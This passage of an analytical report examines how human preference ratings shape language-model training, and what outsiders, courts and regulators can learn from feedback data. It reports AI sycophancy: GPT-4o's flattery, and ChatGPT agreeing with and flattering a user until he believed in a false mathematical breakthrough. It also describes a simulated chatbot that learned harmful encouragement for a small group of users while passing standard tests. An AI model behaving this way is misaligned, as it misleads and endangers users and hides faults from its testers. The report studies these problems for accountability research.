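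Even so, rankings differed between countries. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked higher in the UK. An earlier paper on HUMAINE, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that rankings varied most with age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55.

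Both findings can be true because a ranking averages over thousands of people. Suppose 55% of Americans and 45% of Britons prefer model A to model B, in a sample with equal numbers of each. The share of the variance in their choices that nationality explains is

0.05² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01, or 1%

Guessing a person's choice between A and B from their nationality would be right only 55% of the time. But A would still win in the US and B in the UK, and a few thousand votes would be enough to show this difference. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because many models in the middle of the table are almost tied.

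Training could widen such a gap. If A and B were styles of answer that a starting model used equally often, the reweighting formula at β = 4 would raise A's share of answers to 69% with the American choices and cut it to 31% with the British ones.

HUMAINE also provides evidence on flattery. An AI judge scored each model's sycophancy, and Prolific calculated how a model's odds of winning changed when it scored one standard deviation higher than its rival.

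| Adjustment | Odds ratio for flattery | How often the more flattering of two otherwise equal models wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (all votes pooled) | 1.33 | 57% |
| For each model's overall strength | 1.12 | 53% |

Prolific treats the lower odds ratio as the true effect and attributes the gap to weak models that happen to flatter. That seems backwards, because if the flattering models were weak, they would lose more often, and adjusting for strength would raise the odds ratio. The drop suggests that models which won more also scored higher for flattery. If flattery was part of why they won, the adjustment removed some of its real effect.

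A reward model trained on the raw votes would still learn from the larger association. If 20% of answers were flattering to begin with and β = 4, an odds ratio of 1.33 would raise that share to 44%, while an odds ratio of 1.12 would raise it to 28%. People rewarded substance more than flattery on both measures, with odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.28. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check the AI judge's scores.

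### Training on different people's ratings

Feedback can't teach a preference unless the answers being compared differ, as the example of the secular and religious replies showed. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying to teach two Llama models each of the values from their survey. They used PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge pick the answer that best fitted each value, so the labels didn't depend on who the annotators were.

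Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, had little effect, and the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones on the chosen value only about half the time. The researchers then had a single model write four deliberately diverse answers at once, the method also used for Community Alignment. The models fine-tuned on those answers won roughly 70–90% of the time.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) most directly tests whose ratings matter. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, and many of the responses were offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering. When several people rated the same response, they disagreed in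 about 85% of cases.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a response as toxic. If half of women rated a response as toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of finding a response emotionally aware. If half of white participants found a response emotionally aware, 59% of Black participants would.

Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train copies of seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on ratings from different groups. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. They also trained copies on ratings from the same people, processed in different ways. GPT-4o mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

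| Change in the training data | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point ones | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

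The choice of rater group made a small but statistically significant difference, and only to the quality the group rated. Women's and men's toxicity ratings, for instance, had no clear effect on emotional awareness. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed toxicity more than twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's.

Black and conservative participants had a different idea of which responses were emotionally aware, but GPT-4o mini then scored the models' emotional awareness by its own standard. A lower score could mean that a model had learned a standard different from GPT-4o mini's. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o mini 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether Black or conservative participants would have agreed.

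The consistency across seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven were trained on feedback from the same people. A different sample of men and women might have shown a smaller or larger difference. Training more copies of the models on feedback from random halves of the participants would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

The results on processing are also confounded by the amount of data. Ali and colleagues made the two-point scale by converting five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which left less data. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as a majority vote, and requiring full agreement left very few. That helps explain why requiring full agreement reduced toxicity by only 0.039, while keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242.

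But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote both give one label per response, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and voting reduced it by only 0.158. An average keeps some information about the minority's view and how strongly people felt. This is a reason to doubt the common practice of reducing several people's judgements to a single winner.

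### Whether a rating expresses a settled preference

All of this assumes that people have preferences that ratings can record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart. People may answer a question they have no opinion on to be cooperative, or they may form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

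Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where some participants had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% a preference formed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the percentages don't describe PRISM as a whole.

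An analysis of the PluriHarms data compared the ratings a person gave to two requests considered equivalent. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. However, there were only three equivalent pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

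Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected from a random set of prompts that the person rated

They split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint.

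The appendix supports a smaller figure. Using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline number appears to be their sum. Changing 11% of the labels is still a lot for a step that many companies would treat as routine quality control.

The removed annotators may not have been unreliable. Li and colleagues built their dataset to include requests of varying harmfulness, so a theme can contain both a mild question about self-harm and a dangerous one. Someone who rates both as highly harmful scores as more consistent than someone who distinguishes between them. The measure may therefore favour people who judge by topic, which could partly explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

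Removing the other half would then make a model more cautious without making its labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. They also found that demographics and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Instructions, pay and working conditions

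People's judgements also depend on what they are asked and how they work. The studies in this section differ considerably in both.

| Study | Pay | Instructions | Quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | £9 an hour | Rate answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes one good | Participants had to continue each conversation for at least a second turn |
| Community Alignment | $28–90 an hour, depending on country and education | Choose the best of four answers | Training, attention tests and audits of written explanations |
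| HUMAINE (earlier paper) | £9 an hour | Compare two models on four defined qualities and overall | An AI monitor warned people who made little effort and removed them after three warnings |
| Ali and colleagues | About $5.50 for a task of 10 to 15 minutes | Rate five qualities, each with a short definition | Attention checks and a minimum time; about a quarter of recruits removed |

There is good evidence that annotators' instructions affect their feedback. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold some conversations about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. These instructions changed both what people discussed and which models they preferred. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Two companies could therefore hire the same people and reach different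 views of the same model if only one company told them to concentrate on difficult subjects.

Feedback also depends on the question people are asked at the end. Petrova and colleagues found that participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked which model was better overall, but 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Most everyday conversations probably give people little reason to think one model is safer than the other. If the interface had forced participants to pick a winner on safety, many of their picks would have been close to guesses, and a reward model would have learned from them as if they were real preferences.

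Ghafouri and colleagues found in a follow-up survey that about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content when the wording changed slightly. They recommend replacing broad terms such as "helpful" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete", since one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Checking whether each annotator is consistent wouldn't reveal this problem, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

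There is much less evidence on pay and working conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure leads people to rely on superficial features, and suggest realistic deadlines, pay that doesn't penalise careful work, and an "unsure" option. This advice is sensible and based on survey research, but they didn't test it on annotators. The table doesn't isolate the effect of pay either, because the studies also differ in their tasks and participants.

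A developer could test whether pay, time limits and instructions affect annotators' judgments by randomly assigning annotators to different versions of each, then giving them all the same answers to judge. It should also repeat some items to check whether each annotator is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

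The same experiment would test whether clear rules remove most of the difference between groups, as people who would rather study the finished model predict. None of these studies had the same people judge the same answers with and without detailed rules. Four of the five datasets (counting PluriHarms but not the Community Alignment survey) also used participants recruited through Prolific, who may behave differently from annotators who work full time for an AI company and can ask its researchers questions.

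### Who answers for a safety label

A company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests needs labels that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For clear cases, it hardly matters who provides them. If 80% of people would call a request harmful, a majority of five people chosen at random will call it harmless only 6% of the time. But if 55% would call it harmful, this happens 41% of the time, so the label on a borderline request depends heavily on which five people see it.

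More annotators would make the label more stable, but a majority vote could still be the wrong rule, because helping with a dangerous request can do far more damage than refusing a safe one. If it does ten times as much damage, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance that the request is dangerous is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A company that followed the majority could help with a request even though 40% of its annotators had good reason to think it dangerous.

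The share of annotators who call something harmful isn't the same as the chance of harm. Nor can you tell from an averaged score whether the annotators disagreed about facts or values. If they disagree about facts, such as whether instructions for a reactor would work, the company should ask an expert, because five untrained people may all be wrong. No expert can settle a disagreement about values, such as whether a joke about religion is acceptable, so the company has to decide whose objections count or let users choose within limits.

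Publishing annotators' ages, genders and nationalities would help outsiders only a little, since these traits explain little of how individuals judge. It would be more useful to publish the instructions, the number of people who judged each request, the spread of their ratings, how often annotators gave the same rating when they judged a request again, and the rule that turned ratings into a label. Outsiders could then check how many labels would change under a different rule.

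The developer is responsible for the label. An annotator spends a few minutes on a request, following someone else's instructions, and usually never learns how the label affected the model. The developer chooses the question, the cut-off and how to treat disagreement. It can also overrule the vote, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed a thousand Arena preferences that had gone against refusals. The developer should say who has the authority to overrule votes and keep a record of their reasons.

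## Can outsiders learn from the data what tests of the model miss?

Outsiders can find many of a model's faults by talking to it, but they can rarely tell what caused a fault or whether anyone intended it. Feedback data is most useful for finding the cause. To judge intent, outsiders usually need to know about the company's instructions and internal decisions, which comparisons of responses alone don't record.

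### Four kinds of access

Suppose a chatbot almost never admits that it is unsure. The table shows what an outside researcher could establish with each kind of access.

| Kind of access | Does the behaviour exist? | Why does it exist? | Who chose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the model | Yes: several hundred hard questions would show how often it admits doubt | Rarely: initial training on text, example answers and feedback could all produce the same habit | No |
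| Querying the reward model | No: a low score for doubt doesn't prove that the chatbot learned to avoid it | Partly: if adding "I'm not certain" lowers an answer's score, the reward discourages doubt | No: the reward model may have inherited this from the language model underneath it |
| Reading the comparisons | No: they record judgements made before or during training | Partly: annotators may have rejected doubtful answers, but only training a model would confirm the effect | Partly: they show what annotators picked, but not whether the company asked for it |
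| Reading the annotators' instructions | No: annotators may have ignored them | Partly: they could explain the annotators' choices | Often: an order to mark down hesitant answers would show that the company wanted this |

Of the four kinds of access, only talking to the model can show whether it has the behaviour. Even a researcher with all four might miss the cause without knowing the weight on each reward and what else changed in the same update.

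Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, without any data, but only OpenAI could reveal that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The goblin habit also came to light partly through users, who complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Months later, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from training, and found that the reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned these creatures.

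An outsider could have done some of this work by switching ChatGPT to the Nerdy setting and counting how often it mentioned goblins. With access to the reward model, they could also have replaced "goblin" with another word and seen how the score changed. Neither test would have shown that OpenAI rewarded mentions of the creatures "unknowingly", a claim for which the public has only the company's word.

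### What outsiders found in Arena's data

Arena is a good test of what feedback data can add, because its operator has published votes and conversations. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used them to study both voters and models. For each pair of answers, an AI judge picks the one that shows more of a trait, such as confidence. Matching those picks against people's votes shows whether voters tend to choose the trait. Matching them against the names of the models shows which models have it. The measure is

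strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge finds a difference in the trait. Agreement is how often the voter in those pairs chose the answer with more of the trait. A strength of 0 means that the trait does not help predict the votes, and a negative strength means that voters tended to choose the answer with less of it.

In 10,000 English-language votes from the summer of 2024, structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17. If every pair of answers differed in formatting, this means voters chose the more structured answer 58.5% of the time. If only half of the pairs differed, they chose it in 67% of those pairs. Voters also favoured answers that were more verbose (0.16), more factually correct (0.11) and more confident (0.10).

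These preferences are relevant to a dispute about Meta. In April 2025 the company released its Llama 4 Maverick model while an experimental version was competing on Arena. Some users thought the two behaved differently. The experimental version later became unavailable, but Arena had published its battles (contests between two models). Findeis and colleagues gave the prompts from those battles to the public version and compared its answers with the experimental version's. The table shows the four traits that were among the five most favoured or most avoided in both analyses.

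| Trait | Strength in Arena votes | Strength in the Arena version of Llama 4, compared with the public one |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| More avoidant in tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The Arena version had more of the traits voters chose and less of those they avoided. When the two versions differed in verbosity, the Arena version was wordier more than 98% of the time. It was also far more enthusiastic and used much more bold and italic text.

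This fits the suspicion that Meta tuned a version for Arena's voters, but doesn't prove it. Findeis and colleagues warn that a link between votes and a trait can't establish cause or show what annotators meant to encourage. It also can't show what Meta intended. The AI judge is another weak point, since humans checked its picks on only 101 comparisons. But the researchers' web app, Feedback Forensics, lets anyone read the examples behind each figure.

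The comparison of the two Llama versions also didn't use any votes, only a public record of the missing version's answers. Outsiders could compare versions of other models without seeing feedback data if companies kept old versions available or someone archived their answers.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected other battle records from Arena and found that Meta had 27 private models competing in March 2025 alone, before the release. Google had 10 between January and March. Arena let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best.

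Keeping only the best score can raise a model's rank even if all its variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The gap was within the margin of error, so a developer could gain rank by keeping the lucky score and discarding the other. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The size of the gain from testing many variants is less clear. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

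Developers also had unequal access to Arena's data. Developers that run their own models receive every prompt visitors send to those models, while those whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Old prompts can help developers prepare for later ones, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

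To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of examples. Each copy then answered 500 difficult Arena prompts, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of a small Llama model.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
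|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena, improving their rank without making a generally better model. This is limited evidence, because a model can get better at conversation without scoring higher on multiple-choice questions. The copies also learned by imitating example answers, so the experiment shows the value of Arena's conversations rather than the effect of training on its votes.

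Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they have an interest in the result. But this also let them measure the repeated prompts with data that most outsiders couldn't get, 197,217 conversations that Cohere had received through its own models.

Testing the public version of Llama 4 could not have revealed the 27 private models. The public version was also a different model from the one on Arena.

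### Tracing a behaviour to particular comparisons

A researcher who finds a bias in a reward model may want to know which comparisons caused it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted influence functions for this purpose. An influence function is a statistical method that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

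The researcher first collects a small test set that reflects the judgements they want, such as pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one. For each training comparison, they then calculate

influence = −(gradient of the test penalty)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the comparison's penalty)

A gradient measures how much a penalty would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. The Hessian, H, measures how the gradients change, and so determines how far the parameters move when one comparison gains weight. Multiplying that movement by the test gradient gives the change in the test penalty. A positive result means the comparison makes the reward model worse on the test set.

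Calculating H exactly is impractical for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it. They also compressed the gradient for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They could then process 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours.

To test the method, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and planted errors. In one copy they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Influence scores separated the planted errors from the rest with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, where guessing would score 0.5. The method also beat GPT-4o at finding the errors.

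They then applied it to the original labels, using the test set of concise answers. Reviewers judged 47 labels wrong in the 100 most suspicious comparisons, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The method therefore finds real errors, but 38 of the flagged labels were right and the other 15 were ties.

False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose the influence scores of planted and ordinary comparisons follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.711, a cut-off that caught 70% of the planted sycophantic comparisons would also flag about 40% of the ordinary ones. Because only 4.17% of comparisons were planted, about 13 of every 14 flagged would be ordinary. A company could use such a list to decide what to check first, but not to blame particular annotators.

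The results also depend on the test set. Fifty examples were enough for good results, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when Min and colleagues used examples from a different dataset, HelpSteer2. Someone also has to suspect a bias before they can build a test set for it. Movva and colleagues' method of finding features automatically could help people decide what to look for.

The method also has more basic limits. It assumes that the training penalty has a simple bowl shape, which isn't true for neural networks. The approximation may get worse as models grow, and nobody can check it against an exact answer for large models. The method also scores comparisons one at a time, so if thousands of them each add a little to a bias, none may stand out.

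The main experiments test only the reward model, so they don't show that removing the flagged comparisons would change a chatbot trained with it. To trace the reward model's biases, an outsider would also need its parameters, because querying its scores doesn't provide gradients. With only the comparisons, they could train their own reward model and trace its biases, but the company's might have learned different ones.

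### Why tests might be enough

Preference comparisons can be a poor guide to what a model will do after training. In the *Value Drifts* experiment, labels supporting abortion greatly changed a model's answers with one algorithm and barely changed them with another. Someone who read only the labels would have made the same prediction for both. To predict better, they would also need to know the algorithm, the starting model and the other rewards. If the finished model is available, asking it about abortion is much simpler.

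Researchers can also gather their own feedback. HUMAINE, for example, recruits people to compare companies' current models without using the companies' data. Findeis and colleagues examined another independent collection, MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. All of them favoured verbose answers, but the experts did so less (a strength of 0.30 to 0.32) than the non-experts (0.37) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). Outsiders can therefore learn that different kinds of judge reward length to different degrees without a company's private data, though they would need that data to learn how the company's own annotators judged under its instructions.

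Tests can also track changes over time without feedback data. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 prompts to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini released over about a year, and found that ChatGPT's personality was the least stable.

In the best-known cases (GPT-4o's flattery, the goblins and the odd version of Llama 4), users noticed the behaviour before anyone outside the company knew the cause. These cases are good evidence that testing and ordinary use catch conspicuous faults, but we can learn little from them about inconspicuous ones, because the public hears only about faults that someone found.

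Some faults are hard to find by testing the model. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, standard tests failed to detect that a chatbot had learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it. Corrupted feedback can also cause faults that ordinary tests miss. In both situations, testers could use the data to choose which users or prompts to try.

There is no well-known case of outsiders using a company's private feedback data to find a fault that tests had missed. But outsiders have hardly ever had such data, so the lack of cases isn't strong evidence that the data would be useless. Public data offers a partial example. Movva and colleagues found the preference against refusals in Arena's votes and showed that a reward model learned it, though they didn't train a chatbot to see whether the chatbot would pass the usual safety tests.

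### What a court or a harmed user would need

Knowing the cause matters more when someone has been harmed and wants to hold a company responsible. Different parts of the case would require different records.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the chatbot do? | The saved conversation, the exact version of the model, its system prompt and any stored memories of the user |
| Was this typical? | Repeated tests of the same version, and similar complaints from other users |
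| Did feedback cause it? | Reward scores for the harmful answer and safer alternatives, the relevant comparisons or user reactions, and ideally a copy of the model trained without the suspected reward |
| Did the company choose it, or accept the risk? | Annotators' instructions, the weights on each reward, test results from before the release, and a record of who approved it and why |

Some claims need only part of this. If a state argues that a company advertised an unsafe product as safe, what the company knew and told the public may matter more than how the fault arose. The cause matters if the claim is that the company trained the fault into the model, or could have avoided it by training differently. A regulator could look for patterns across many users, while one person may have only their own conversation.

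In December 2025, a group of American state Attorneys General (2025) sent a letter about sycophantic and delusional answers to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that RLHF "is known to encourage" answers that match users' beliefs, and that giving too much influence to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make this worse. They cited Sharma and colleagues' research on sycophancy and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update. The first claim is stronger than Sharma and colleagues' finding, which was only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

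The letter asked companies to train everyone who provides feedback to handle sycophantic and delusional answers, and to accept independent audits that regulators could review. It also asked companies that discover such answers to publish the specific changes they make to their training data and fine-tuning. Publishing these changes would give outsiders some of the evidence in the table, although a description of a change is easier to dispute than the records behind it.

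Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says ChatGPT's early training included reinforcement learning from human trainers, and that by default the product uses people's conversations to improve itself. It describes sycophancy as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". OpenAI says the flattery in GPT-4o was a mistake. Reward weights and internal discussions from before the release could help a court decide between these explanations.

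Florida didn't claim to have such records when it sued. The complaint rests on OpenAI's public statements and, for everything else, on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes to be true without direct knowledge. Much of its evidence about sycophancy comes from conversations with ChatGPT. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 chats, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites a former OpenAI safety researcher's review of chats with one user who, with ChatGPT's encouragement, had come to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with the user in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

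The review is strong evidence of how ChatGPT treated this user. The count of "yes" and "no" is weaker evidence, because many of the users may have been right. Neither can show whether the agreement came from thumbs-up ratings, paid annotators, example answers or something else.

A subpoena could produce better evidence. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served one on June 12 on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy, among other subjects. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, links the interest in sycophancy to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). None of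 these accounts mentions the states receiving comparisons, reward scores or annotators' instructions.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, describe the shared allegation: that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Arizona's attorney general came closest to a claim about feedback. A press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) accused OpenAI of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement". The accusation is about training in general, so it would cover training on example answers as well as on human judgements.

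OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. No court had found the allegations to be true when the states sued.

If the states have to prove that training caused the tendency, they will need more than documents. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so experts could test its behaviour again only if the company had kept a copy of the relevant version and its system prompt. To test the effect of the thumbs-up reward, they would also need the starting model and the training data, or a company willing to run the comparison under court supervision.

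## What wider access would cost and how controlled access could work

The loss of privacy from letting researchers see feedback data depends partly on how many people already see it. For ChatGPT conversations, those people include hundreds of contractors.

### Who already reads users' conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring these contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the answers. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which can include whole conversations. Part of the contractors' job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

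International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* gives more detail from the same investigation. A reviewer summarises what the user wanted, then scores several versions of the answer on a scale of one to seven. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. In some conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret.

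OpenAI first runs the conversations through a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter, a program it has released to the public. The public version masks names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that this version found 98% of the personal details in a standard test. At that rate, if errors were independent, the filter would miss at least one detail in about 10% of conversations containing five.

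Real conversations contain other clues. The filter can miss uncommon names and initials, and it often keeps context that isn't strongly linked to a person (OpenAI, 2026). If a user mentions being the only vet on a small island and getting treatment for depression, the filter might mask nothing.

The setting that allows this use of conversations is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. Deleting them may not help either, because copies could already be in a dataset, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer at first, then pointed to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice there was at least two years old.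 Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have opted in.

Four Meta contractors said they repeatedly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses in or beside users' chats, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. One found personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see certain personal information.

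Contractors already read users' conversations, so giving a dozen vetted researchers access would add few readers. But a researcher with a copy of the whole dataset could search it for a particular person, while a contractor reads one conversation at a time. Users who didn't know that contractors read their conversations also haven't agreed to let researchers read them.

### What European law asks for

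The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information that someone could link to a particular person. A company needs a legal basis for using this data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. It must tell people what it will do with their data and who will receive it, and use no more than it needs. Information about health, religion, politics or sex life has extra protection. The regulation allows some leeway to reuse data for scientific research, but only with safeguards.

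Removing names before sharing data doesn't remove the duty to tell people about the sharing. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that the duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify anyone. Italy's regulator had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for using personal data without an adequate legal basis.

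A company that wants to let researchers study conversations should say so in its privacy notice before it collects the data. Older conversations would probably be harder to share, because users may have seen a notice that mentioned only product improvement.

### Twenty million conversations for a lawsuit

A US court has already forced OpenAI to share conversations with people it didn't choose. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The order came with several limits:

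- OpenAI removes identifying details first.
- The sample covers consumer accounts from December 2022 to November 2024, and no business customers.
- Only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants may see the newspaper's copy, and they may not publish it outside the court process.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these limits and adds that the company would push for the conversations to be read in a secure environment. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to a group of authors.

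OpenAI (2025) objected in court that its process removes names and numbers but leaves private facts about people's health, money or immigration status, and that people can sometimes work out who wrote anonymous text. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches by 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. This shows the danger is real, but AOL made the searches public, while the lawyers in this case are under a court confidentiality order. OpenAI's objection is also harder to accept after Project Lily, in which its own contractors read conversations that had been through a similar process.

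As an alternative, OpenAI proposed searching the sample for passages from the publishers' work and handing over only the matches. The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, contained such passages. Programs called classifiers would sort the rest by type of use, so nobody would have to read them. OpenAI had already used classifiers to study a million messages for a report on how people use ChatGPT, without letting its researchers see the text.

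District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on January 5, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations, with the privacy safeguards still to be discussed (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

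The case shows that a court can consider this kind of sharing proportionate if there are enough safeguards. It doesn't give researchers any rights, because the publishers obtained the conversations as evidence for a lawsuit.

### Personal details in public datasets

WildChat is the best-studied dataset of real conversations that anyone can download. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models, and users agreed twice to have their chats published, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes. The creators removed personal details, disguised users' internet addresses and gave locations no more precise than a state. *WildChat* (2024) states that these steps made it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual.

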